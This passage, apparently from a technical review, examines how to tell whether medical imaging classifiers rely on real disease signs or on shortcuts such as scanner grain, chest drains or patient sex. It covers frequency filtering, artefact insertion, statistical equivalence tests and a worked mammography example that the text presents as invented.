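Under the 2023 criterion, a sign that was both sufficient and specific would not count as a shortcut, because it would cause few false alarms. The 2025 criterion ignores false alarms and requires only that the network still recognise enough of the category. A small set of frequencies that reliably revealed microcalcifications would therefore count as a shortcut under the 2025 criterion. Wang and colleagues found that their shortcuts were not always harmful. Networks that used them did well on unfamiliar photographs that preserved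 texture but badly on sketches and cartoons.

The search could also miss microcalcifications. A point-like speck contains all frequencies in equal strength, and it is bright at one spot because their crests coincide there. If a filter keeps a scattered 5% of the frequencies, the speck keeps about 5% of its height, while random noise keeps 22% of its standard deviation. The speck's height relative to the noise therefore falls by a factor of about 4.5. A network that depended entirely on such specks might then fail the test, and the search would find no small set of sufficient frequencies.

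### Planting a shortcut on purpose

With real images, nobody knows in advance which features are shortcuts, so Lu and colleagues added known ones. They used two small tasks, telling malignant from benign lung nodules in CT slices and injured from healthy ligaments in knee MRI. Each task had 375 training images, with 1,033 test images for CT and 871 for MRI. They simulated the noise of a lower X-ray dose in the CT images and applied a common noise-removal method to the MRI images. Both artefacts changed mainly the middle and high frequencies.

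They added the artefact to some of the diseased training images, for example half, and to none of the healthy ones. In the test set they added it only to the healthy images, and to all of them. A network that relied only on the artefact would have an AUC of (1 + 0.5 − 0)/2, or 0.75, on images like those in the training set, and (1 + 0 − 1)/2, or 0, on the test set. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the network was a moderately good diagnostic tool.

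The networks were 50-layer ResNets pretrained on either 1.2 million ImageNet photographs or 1 million radiological images from RadImageNet. Both kinds did well when the artefact kept its link with the disease. When the team reversed the link, the ImageNet networks did much worse than the RadImageNet ones. Networks without pretraining gave erratic results on so few images. Lu and colleagues plot the AUCs but do not list their values, so the exact size of the gap is unavailable.

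They explain the gap by the networks' gradient profiles, which they call learning priorities. The ImageNet networks already responded more strongly to middle and high frequencies before medical training, and that training left the difference largely unchanged. Where the profile overlapped with the artefact's spectrum, the network overfitted to the artefact, learning a pattern that held only in its training images. Comparing two sets of starting weights would be weak evidence for this link on its own, since the image collections differ in many ways besides frequency. The link is more convincing because the profile and the vulnerability also shifted together when the team edited the training images.

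A network that responds strongly to high frequencies would presumably also learn a faint real sign in that band more quickly, so the response is not in itself a fault. Lu and colleagues planted only artefacts, so their results show which networks are vulnerable to a high-frequency shortcut, but not whether a network that uses high frequencies has learned one. A second experiment could plant simulated microcalcifications in the same band and check whether the vulnerable networks also learn those faster.

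### Low frequencies can mislead too

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which the answer lies in fine, repeated patterns, such as identifying fabrics, types of ground and tissue under a microscope. Networks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, the opposite of the usual problem, and removing these frequencies improved accuracy. The largest gains across all the tasks were 10% on images from the same source and 40% on altered images.

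The team used the cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that arranges an image's waves in a square with the lowest frequency in the top left corner. Frequency rises along the diagonal from that corner, so they treated each line of waves crossing the diagonal as one component. They set the lowest-frequency components to zero in both the training and test images, converted the results back into images and trained a network from scratch. They repeated this, removing more components each time.

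The medical task used about 77,000 image patches of colorectal tissue in 14 classes. The team trained the networks in the first two rows of the table only on these patches. The other two are large models already trained on many tissue images, and the team added only a final layer to each.

| Network | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy without the lowest frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84% | 88% |
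| ViT-Small, average of six training settings | 78.5% | 82.1% without one component, 82.7% without seven |
| CONCH | 82% | Falls sharply |
| Hibou-L | 90% | Stays about the same, then falls |

The first component is a single number per colour channel, the channel's average brightness. Removing it accounts for 3.6 of the 4.2 percentage points that ViT-Small gained. In stained tissue, average colour depends on the type of tissue, the stain, the thickness of the slice and the scanner. Removing it gives all the patches the same average colour, much as laboratories do when they standardise stain colours. The gain may therefore come from an easier training task, and does not prove that the network had relied on a link between average colour and the label that would fail on other data.

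Şirin and colleagues measured how much a network relied on each component by removing that component from the test images only. Accuracy on the colorectal task fell by 24% without the lowest component. But the network was trained on coloured tissue, which included no patches without an average colour, so distribution shift probably contributes to the drop.

The 40% gain was measured on test images with artificial fog added, and the text gives no separate figure for colorectal tissue. Fog mostly adds smooth, low-frequency brightness, so the filter removes much of the fog along with the supposed shortcut. Results with artificial blur were mixed. No colorectal network was evaluated on slides from another laboratory, which would have been the relevant test for a stain shortcut.

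Despite these reservations, the colorectal result is a good reason not to judge a feature by its frequency band. Removing most of the high frequencies from training and test images barely changed accuracy, so the useful detail seems to lie above the few lowest frequencies but well below the highest.

### Images on which a classifier fails

A frequency analysis can also start from a classifier's errors. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped chest X-rays by the shape of their spectra, without using the diagnoses or the network's scores. All three work at AZmed, which makes software for reading X-rays, but they tested standard networks on public datasets, not the company's product.

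For each image, they averaged the strength of the waves across all directions at each spatial frequency to get a curve of strength against frequency. They then grouped images whose curves had similar shapes, regardless of overall strength. The networks had trained on images from Stanford and were tested on recognising one of three findings in images from Stanford and three other collections. Their AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and share of diseased patients, in some cases nearly twice as much.

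Performance differed most for images with unusual spectra, which the team pooled from groups of fewer than ten. In one American collection, the AUC for effusions (fluid around the lung) was 0.835 overall but 0.645 among these outliers. Splitting the same images by age, sex or X-ray direction gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so those characteristics would not have revealed the weakness.

The contrast is less certain than it looks because the paper does not state how many outliers there were. If there were 20 diseased and 20 healthy images, an AUC of 0.645 would have a standard error of about 0.09. Across the nine combinations of finding and outside collection, the outliers did worse than average in seven and better in two. On images from Stanford, they did not differ markedly from the other groups, which suggests that unfamiliarity is part of the cause.

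A hospital can use this method to identify images on which a network may be unreliable, but the method doesn't show which features the network uses. Suppose a network recognises an effusion by the real boundary between fluid and lung. Noise makes that boundary harder to see, so the network makes more errors on images with a noisy spectrum. A network that used the noise itself as a shortcut could produce the same pattern of errors. Radiologists might also do worse on those images, but Halimi and colleagues did not test radiologists.

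### The chest drain

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. A drain on an X-ray therefore predicts the label "pneumothorax" well, but it shows only that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Patients without a drain need the network most.

Radiologists can easily see a drain, and its frequencies would not arouse suspicion. It has sharp edges, but adult drains are roughly 3 to 12 mm wide, and a width of 8 mm corresponds to a frequency of about 0.06 cycles per millimetre. The main sign of the disease itself is a fine line at the edge of the collapsed lung, about 1 mm wide or less, which corresponds to at least 0.5 cycles per millimetre. A Gaussian filter with a cutoff of 0.25 cycles per millimetre keeps 97% of a wave at 0.06 and 14% of a wave at 0.5. A network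 that relied on the drain could therefore pass this blurring test, while one that relied on the lung's edge would fail it.

The usual evidence for the shortcut is a difference in accuracy between patients with and without drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUC of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. Severity could explain some of this gap, since doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see.

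Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and medical reports. They left the part that processes images unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths, training each to recognise pneumothorax from what the model had computed up to that point. The final probe's AUC was 0.839 overall, 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without.

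The small gap of 0.028 does not show that MedCLIP ignores drains. If each AUC compares patients only within the same group, as the study's division suggests, then the patients being compared all have the same drain status, and the drain cannot affect their ranking. It could affect the ranking only in comparisons across the groups. In the study's test set, 63% of the images with a pneumothorax and 46% of the others had a drain according to the labels. With these proportions, the three published AUCs would fit a network that ignores drains and has an AUC of about 0.85 in comparisons across the groups, whichever patient has the drain. They would fit equally well with a network that has an AUC of 0.95 when only the diseased patient has a drain and 0.64 when only the healthy patient does.

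Pedersen and colleagues also used probes at different depths to look for a further clue. They cite earlier work with artificial shortcuts, which found that noise spread over the whole image affected a network's early layers, while a red square in one place affected later ones. In MedCLIP, the pneumothorax probes' confidence began to differ between groups at the 13th of 16 blocks. The team considers this consistent with a localised shortcut such as a drain, but a real sign could produce the same pattern, because the edge of a collapsed lung is also localised.

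The results for scanners are even weaker. In a Spanish collection, the probes showed early jumps in confidence that resembled the effect of spread-out noise, but one of the two scanner makes contributed only four test images with a pneumothorax. Images from that make also had a letter "R" in the corner, which a network could use as a localised shortcut.

The drain labels were also unreliable. People had labelled the drains in patients with a pneumothorax, but a program had labelled those in everyone else. When the team looked at five images, three labelled "no drain" contained a drain.

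### Whether the cue follows the lesion

A real sign usually appears where the disease is and moves with the patient's body, while a scanner trace tends to cover the whole image or stay in one place on the detector. A method called OSCAR uses location to look for shortcuts that people cannot see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, tested it on pleural effusion, with the patient's sex as the possible shortcut. OSCAR compares three networks:

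- the network under suspicion, which predicts effusion;
- a reference network, which predicts effusion but has trained on equal numbers of men and women with and without it;
- a network that predicts sex.

For each network, the method divides the images into regions and ranks them by how much they contribute to the output. It then takes the rankings of the suspected network and the sex network, and subtracts from each the part that the reference network's ranking can predict. If $e_{\text{suspect}}$ and $e_{\text{sex}}$ are what remains, the measure of shortcut learning is

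$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\left(e_{\text{suspect}},\, e_{\text{sex}}\right)$$

A value near 1 means that the suspected network gives more weight than the reference does to the regions that reveal sex, while a value near 0 means that it shows no such tendency.

To create a shortcut, the team trained the suspected network on images from 4,975 women with an effusion and 4,975 men without one, plus 25 men with an effusion and 25 women without one. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network's design and how the team divided the images. It moved towards zero as the team added more men with an effusion and women without one, so the measure responds to the strength of the shortcut.

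As with race, finding information about sex inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the internal features of both ResNet-50 networks, with an AUC of 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one. The two networks contained nearly the same information about sex, but the biased network's accuracy on its worst-performing group was much lower.

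OSCAR requires a suspected shortcut, such as sex, to be labelled for each patient. The maps in its main experiments come from the last stage of the network, which for a ResNet-50 and a 224-pixel image is a grid of 7 by 7 cells. On an adult chest X-ray, each cell is about 50 to 60 mm across, which is far too coarse to separate a thin line from a drain beside it. Even a finer map might not distinguish a sign of effusion from a sign of sex, because fluid collects at the bottom of the lungs, where the shadow of breast tissue often lies.

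A cue that lies away from the lesion may still be diagnostic, as radiologists' first impressions of healthy breasts suggest. If it is, it should differ between women imaged on the same scanner, unlike a trace of the scanner itself.

### Whether it survives matching on site and treatment

Some predictions are so implausible that a shortcut is the only reasonable explanation. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science reports accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the team used more than 25,000 X-rays. They concluded that the predictions were not due to chance, but that knees contain no hidden information about diet.

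It is hard to judge how strong the signal was from the percentages alone. If 70% of the patients avoided beer, a program that always answered "avoids beer" would be right 70% of the time. A real signal could also come from ordinary anatomy. Men tend to have larger knees than women and may drink more beer, so a network could predict beer drinking from bone size alone. It could also use differences between clinics or time periods. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

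Researchers could test these explanations by matching drinkers with non-drinkers of the same sex and similar age who were imaged at the same clinic in the same year. If the network can no longer tell the two groups apart, its signal came from one of the matched characteristics. If it still can, something else links the images to drinking, though that link need not be biological.

For a diagnosis, the list should also include treatment. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, as do 10 of 100 patients without one. A network that detects only the drain has an AUC of 0.75 overall, but 0.5 among patients with drains and 0.5 among those without. If we compare the 40 pneumothorax patients who have no drain with the 10 patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, the AUC is 0, because the network scores everyone in the second group above everyone in the first. This last comparison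 is the real-patient equivalent of Lu and colleagues' test with planted noise, and the MedCLIP results don't include it.

However, treatment depends on the disease, so matching patients on treatment also changes which cases remain. Patients without a drain may have smaller lung collapses, in which case even a network that uses only the lung's edge would do worse on them. The network can be compared with radiologists who read the same images without knowing the diagnosis. If their accuracy drops as much as the network's, the remaining cases are probably just harder.

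### Whether the effect goes when the artefact goes

The most direct evidence comes from comparing images that differ only in the suspected artefact. To test for a scanner trace, researchers can reconstruct two versions of a scan from the same raw CT measurements. To test for a drain, they can use X-rays that some patients have from shortly before and after doctors inserted it. If the network's score for pneumothorax rises after insertion even though the amount of air is the same or smaller, the drain is the likely cause.

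Filtering can isolate only some artefacts. A notch filter can remove the stripes left by an anti-scatter grid, but a chest drain shares its frequencies with ribs, vessels and the edges of the lung, so any filter that removed it would remove them too. Researchers would have to edit the drain out of the image instead, and the edit itself could change the network's output.

A change in the score therefore needs a control, such as the same alteration applied to an equal area elsewhere or to images without the artefact. If the score changes only when the artefact is altered, the network probably uses it. If the score doesn't change, the test rules out that artefact but no others. For soft tissue lesions in mammograms, nobody has identified a particular artefact that explains the networks' dependence on high frequencies, so researchers would first need a candidate to remove.

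## Carrying out the whole test on one model

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a mammogram classifier relies on clinically meaningful detail. The classifier and its results are invented, but the statistical formulas and the published studies are real. The classifier's developers trained it at one hospital on full-size images with 0.1 mm pixels. The team tests it on new exams from the same hospital: 400 cancers visible only as microcalcifications, 400 visible only as soft tissue lesions, and 3,000 healthy exams.

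The team measures the detection rate, the share of cancers that score above a threshold. For each version of the images, it resets the threshold so that 10% of healthy exams exceed it. Otherwise, a filter that lowered every score equally would appear to reduce diagnostic ability. On unfiltered images, the classifier detects 80% of cancers of each type.

### Predictions before any filtering

Before filtering anything, the team writes down the expected band for each type of lesion. Microcalcifications lie mainly at 1 to 5 cycles per millimetre, the bulk of masses below 0.1, and spicules and the lines of architectural distortions at 0.5 to 2.5. The main filter is a Gaussian with a cutoff of 1 cycle per millimetre. The team predicts a large loss for microcalcifications, some loss for soft tissue lesions with spicules or distortion, and a change of less than 5 percentage points for the other soft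 tissue lesions. Without a written prediction, the team could explain almost any result afterwards, for example by attributing a loss on masses to their borders and the absence of a loss to their brightness.

The team converts the cutoff to cycles per image separately for each mammogram. To rule out mistakes in the units, it checks the filter on a pattern of stripes at 1 cycle per millimetre, which should keep 61% of its contrast. The team filters the full-size images before the classifier's own software processes them. If that software shrank the images to 0.5 mm pixels, the classifier would never receive frequencies above 1 cycle per millimetre, and the team would learn little about microcalcifications from the test.

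### Setting a margin and a sample size

An ordinary significance test cannot support a prediction that almost nothing will change. A non-significant drop may be tiny, or the test may have included too few cancers to detect a large one.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test for such claims. The team first chooses a margin, the largest change it would consider unimportant, here 5 percentage points. It then tests two hypotheses: that the detection rate falls by at least 5 points, and that it rises by at least 5 points. If the team rejects both at the 5% level, it concludes that the two rates are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

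| Estimated change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −3 to +1 | Equivalent |
| −1 point | −8 to +6 | Undecided |
| −2 points | −3 to −1 | A real loss, but too small to matter |

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect worth caring about. Published margins in breast imaging vary. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* uses 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity, while *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* allows a 10-point loss of sensitivity. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* uses a margin of 0.05 in AUC. All three tested non-inferiority, which means checking only whether the new method is worse by more than the margin.

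The number of readings needed to detect a difference between two detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

per condition. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 80% and 70%, the formula gives about 290 independent readings per condition.

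Testing the same lesions with and without the filter usually reduces the number needed, because only lesions whose result changes affect the comparison. If the classifier finds 13% of all lesions only without the filter and 3% only with it, about 125 lesions are enough. If the two results for each lesion were unrelated, about 300 would be needed. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, give an example with accuracies of 95% and 90% that requires 438 patients if everyone has both tests, or 435 in each of two separate groups. The figure of 438 assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If the less accurate test made all of the better test's errors plus some others, about 155 patients would be enough.

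Adding radiologists helps less than adding lesions, because radiologists tend to agree about the same lesion. If $m$ radiologists read each lesion and their answers have a correlation of $\rho$, dividing the number of readings by $1 + (m-1)\rho$ gives the equivalent number of independent readings. With a correlation of 0.3, ten radiologists reading 30 lesions produce 300 readings, equivalent to about 81 independent ones. Adding more radiologists could never raise that number above 100 for the same 30 lesions. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists and 25 to 100 diseased cases.

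*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes the most efficient design for a given number of readers and cases, in which every reader sees every case under every condition. With filtered mammograms, however, radiologists might remember a lesion from a sharper version of the same image. Spacing the sessions weeks apart would reduce this problem, which doesn't arise for a classifier that stays fixed during the test.

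Showing equivalence within 5 points requires even more cancers. If filtering changes the result for 10% of lesions, equally often in each direction, a paired test needs about 340 lesions for 80% power. Using separate lesions in each condition would require about 1,100 per condition at a detection rate of 80%. The 400 cancers of each type are therefore enough for the paired test but would be hard to collect. In a screening population where fewer than 0.5% of women have cancer, finding 800 cancers would require screening more than 160,000 women.

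### Results by lesion type

Filtering the test images lowers the detection rate from 80% to 45% for microcalcifications and from 80% to 70% for soft tissue lesions. Of the 400 soft tissue lesions, the classifier misses 52 it had found and finds 12 it had missed. The 95% interval for this 10-point drop is 6 to 14 points, so the drop exceeds the margin.

The prediction for microcalcifications was correct, but the one for soft tissue lesions was wrong. Performance fell by 10 points both on the 250 soft tissue lesions without spicules or distortion and on the 150 with them, which suggests that fine lines are not the main cause of the drop. With groups this small, a difference of about 8 points between them could be due to chance.

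These results show that filtering affects the classifier. For either type of lesion, the drop in performance could come from losing real fine detail, losing a trace of the equipment, or a lack of blurred images in the training data.

### Results after retraining

The team trains five new networks on filtered images and five on unfiltered ones to see how much the results vary between training runs. The networks trained on unfiltered images detect 79–81% of each type of cancer. Those trained and tested on filtered images detect an average of 50% of microcalcifications and 75% of soft tissue lesions. A network might learn to amplify the waves that a Gaussian filter weakens but doesn't remove, so the team repeats the training with an ideal filter and gets nearly the same averages.

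If the retraining worked well, unfamiliarity with filtered images cannot explain the whole loss for either type of lesion. For microcalcifications, 30 of the 35 lost points were still missing after retraining, as expected if the filter had removed the specks. For soft tissue lesions, 5 of the 10 lost points were still missing, so the high band carried some information that the new networks could not replace. That information could be a sign of cancer or a trace of the equipment. The 5 points that retraining recovered could reflect unfamiliarity or detail that the new networks learned to do without.

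### Filtering inside and outside the marked regions

Radiologists place a 25 mm box around each biopsied lesion. The team then measures how the original classifier responds to blurring in different areas. As a control, the team blurs a box of the same size elsewhere in the same breast. In healthy breasts, it blurs boxes at positions copied from the cancer cases. The blur fades out at the edges so it leaves no visible seam.

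| Area filtered | Microcalcifications detected | Soft tissue lesions detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Box around the lesion | 48% | 79% |
| Equal box elsewhere | 79% | 79% |
| Everything outside the lesion box | 77% | 71% |
| Whole image | 45% | 70% |

For microcalcifications, blurring the lesion lowers performance by 32 points, while blurring an equal area elsewhere lowers it by 1 point. This rules out a trace spread evenly over the image as the main cause. It doesn't show that the specks are responsible, because the blurred box also contains surrounding tissue.

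Blurring soft tissue lesions lowers the network's performance no more than blurring the control boxes does. The team set a margin of 2 points for this comparison in advance, because 5 points would be too wide when the total loss is only 10. The 90% interval for the difference, −1.6 to +1.6 points, falls within that margin. The lesions' borders and spicules are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the loss. It could still come from a sign of cancer elsewhere in the breast, a trace left by the imaging equipment, or the network's unfamiliarity with blurred images.

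### Inserting a lesion or an artefact

The team edits the images so that each pair differs in only one respect. It inserts images of calcium specks from biopsy specimens into healthy mammograms, and the share of these exams above the threshold rises from 10% to 65%. When it instead inserts scrambled copies, whose waves have the same strengths but no longer line up to form specks, the share is only 12%. The classifier therefore responds to the specks and not merely to the added high-frequency content.

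For soft tissue lesions, the team needs to identify a clinically irrelevant feature that the classifier might be using. According to the hospital's records, women who have felt a lump usually go to a clinic with an older machine, which leaves a distinctive grain in its images. That machine produced 60% of the exams with soft tissue cancers, but only 20% of the healthy exams and 20% of those with microcalcifications. The classifier's score exceeds the threshold on 18% of healthy exams from the older machine and 8% of those from the newer one. This difference could be due to the grain or to something else about the women who go to that clinic.

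The cleanest comparison would be to image the same women on both machines. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that such studies are less common in imaging, partly because some would expose patients to extra radiation. The team instead swaps the grain between healthy exams from the two machines. The share of exams above the threshold rises from 8% to 18% when they receive the older machine's grain, and falls from 18% to 8% when they receive the newer machine's. Swapping grain between exams from the same machine changes nothing. These results rule out differences between the women as the cause of the higher scores, but they don't show how much of the loss under filtering comes from the grain.

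### Editing X-rays with a generative model

Inserting specks or exchanging grain is fairly simple, but adding an enlarged heart is harder because it changes much of a chest X-ray. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used a generative model to make such edits. A user supplies an X-ray and a short description such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). The program adds noise to a compressed version of the image, then removes it in steps guided by the description. This is meant to add the finding without changing the rest of the patient's anatomy.

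The team added each of eight findings separately to 100 normal X-rays, producing 800 images. Two readers each judged 400 of them without knowing the descriptions, and considered 93% of the images realistic. Six of the findings each appeared in 89–99% of the images meant to show them. The team excluded the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, from the later experiments because the program added them less reliably. The readers saw no unedited images for comparison, which may have made the realism ratings too favourable.

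Cooke and colleagues then gave pairs of original and edited X-rays to four existing diagnostic models. Adding one finding often raised the scores for others. In Ark+, the model with the least evidence of shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the findings tested by 20 to 58 percentile points, where a percentile is a score's rank among the model's scores for the whole collection. The team concluded that the models use one abnormality as a shortcut for predicting others.

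Some of these increases in score may be correct, because the program often added findings the user had not requested. Readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of images with added oedema (fluid in the lungs) and in 35–50% of those with other added findings.

The generator may also leave high-frequency traces. Compressing and rebuilding an image can smooth its noise or add faint patterns, and only the edited images went through this process. A classifier might respond to these traces instead of the added finding. Two of the models gave higher scores for oedema whatever finding the generator had added, which a shared trace could explain, although some edited images did show oedema. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes that people cannot see. A useful control would be to put the original through the same generator with a request for a normal X-ray, then compare the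 result with the edited version.

RoentMod would be a poor tool for inserting microcalcifications, even after retraining on mammograms. It uses a standard compression network that represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels with only a few numbers. At 0.1 mm per pixel, a block is 0.8 mm wide, several times the width of a small microcalcification.

### Repeating the test at another hospital

The team next chooses a hospital where the suspected link is absent. The hospital images every woman on the same machine, so grain cannot help distinguish women with cancer from healthy women. The machine's detector is fine enough to record microcalcifications, and the test again includes 400 cancers of each type.

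| Network and test images | Microcalcifications detected | Soft tissue lesions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unfiltered | 79% | 76% |
| Original, filtered | 44% | 71% |
| Retrained, filtered | 49% | 75% |

For microcalcifications, the loss after retraining is still 30 points, so the fine detail is useful at both hospitals. For soft tissue lesions, the loss is only 1 point, with a 90% interval of −1.3 to +3.3, which rules out a loss as large as the 5 points at the first hospital. This fits the evidence that those 5 points came from the older machine's grain.

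The original classifier still loses 5 points on soft tissue lesions when the team filters only the test images. To find out why, the team replaces each exam's fine detail with that of another woman of similar age and breast density, imaged on the same machine. The classifier still detects 75% of these lesions. It therefore seems to need a normal amount of fine detail, but not the patient's own. Most of the loss probably occurs because the classifier was not trained on blurred images.

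### From results to verdicts

The classifier's use of microcalcifications is valid because they are a known sign. Its loss of performance on soft tissue lesions has two causes, a probable shortcut and unfamiliarity, so a single verdict on the whole classifier would be misleading.

| Verdict | Loss after retraining on filtered images | Where blurring matters | Effect of edits | Hospital without the suspected link |
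|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid known sign | Usually remains | More at the lesion than in equal areas elsewhere | Inserting the sign raises the score, but a scrambled copy does not | The band still helps |
| Probable shortcut | Often remains where the link holds | At the artefact or across the image | Adding the artefact to healthy exams raises the score | The band stops helping |
| Unexplained but possibly valid signal | Remains | Often away from the marked lesion | No suspected artefact changes the score, but exchanging detail between similar patients does | The band still helps among similar patients imaged in the same way |
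| Mere unfamiliarity with blurred images | Disappears | Roughly in proportion to the area blurred | Exchanging detail between similar patients barely changes the score | Blurring still lowers accuracy, and retraining restores it |

Some results will not fit any row. If retraining removes the loss but exchanging fine detail changes the scores, the classifier probably uses a feature that other information can replace. The team then has to use the edits to determine whether that feature is a sign of disease or an artefact. If the intervals are too wide to separate two rows, the team needs more cases to reach a verdict.

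### What to do with each verdict

If the classifier relies on a valid known sign, the hospital should keep that dependence and protect the image quality it requires. The main filter spreads each point with a standard deviation of 0.16 mm. A straight-line movement of about 0.55 mm during the exposure causes the same spread along its direction. If motion blur has a similar effect to the filter, such a movement could make the classifier miss nearly half the microcalcifications it would otherwise detect. The hospital should therefore check images for blur before the classifier scores them, repeat poor exposures and avoid heavy compression.

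If a network does worse on filtered images only because they are unfamiliar, developers can train it on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered images, then test each lesion type separately. Makino and colleagues suggest in their preprint that training on filtered images makes networks more likely to use low-frequency features. But a network trained only on filtered images would be a poor replacement for the invented classifier, because it would detect 50% of microcalcifications instead of 80%. If a hospital's images are almost always sharp, rejecting the occasional blurred one may be enough.

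The best remedy for a probable shortcut is to collect data that break the link between machine and diagnosis. Here, that means more healthy women imaged on the older machine and more soft tissue cancers imaged on the newer one. Until those data are available, swapping grain at random during training could help. The team should then repeat the grain test on the new classifier, with an equivalence margin for the difference between machines.

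Training on edited images can also help to break a misleading link. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of real and edited X-rays and compared it with an existing model trained only on real X-rays from the same American collection. At a Spanish hospital, the new network's AUC was 0.01 to 0.11 higher for five findings and 0.01 lower for lung masses. But each edit requested only one finding, and the new network tended to underestimate a finding when another was present, so the edits had replaced the original link with a weaker misleading one in the opposite direction.

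The team should investigate an unexplained signal further rather than filter it out, because it could be an early sign of cancer. The gain that Raat and Evans report on mammograms taken years before a lesion was visible makes that possibility worth taking seriously. The team can apply the classifier to old mammograms and check whether women with high scores later developed cancer more often than similar women imaged on the same machine. Until then, hospitals should use the classifier only with the types of machine on which the team has tested it.

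### Why blurring every image is the wrong remedy

Blurring a network's input might seem a simpler solution, since it can make networks behave more like people. Wolff and colleagues blurred photographs at test time, without retraining the network. This made its errors more like people's and raised its preference for shape over texture from 60% to 96%, the same as the human average. When the team optimised a filter to make the errors as human-like as possible, the result was also mainly a low-pass filter.

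The same blur would erase microcalcifications. Its standard deviation was 2.5 pixels in images 224 pixels wide, or about 2.2 mm in a mammogram that covers 200 mm. A smooth speck 0.25 mm wide would keep about 0.2% of its peak contrast, while a smooth 12 mm mass would keep 84%. Even in the full-size image, where 2.5 pixels span only 0.25 mm, the speck would keep just 15%.

The people in that experiment saw each photograph only briefly, whereas a radiologist has time to zoom in on a mammogram. Whether the eye can see a detail depends on how large it appears, so enlarging a speck can make it visible. Enlarging the image does not help a network recover a speck that a filter has almost entirely removed.
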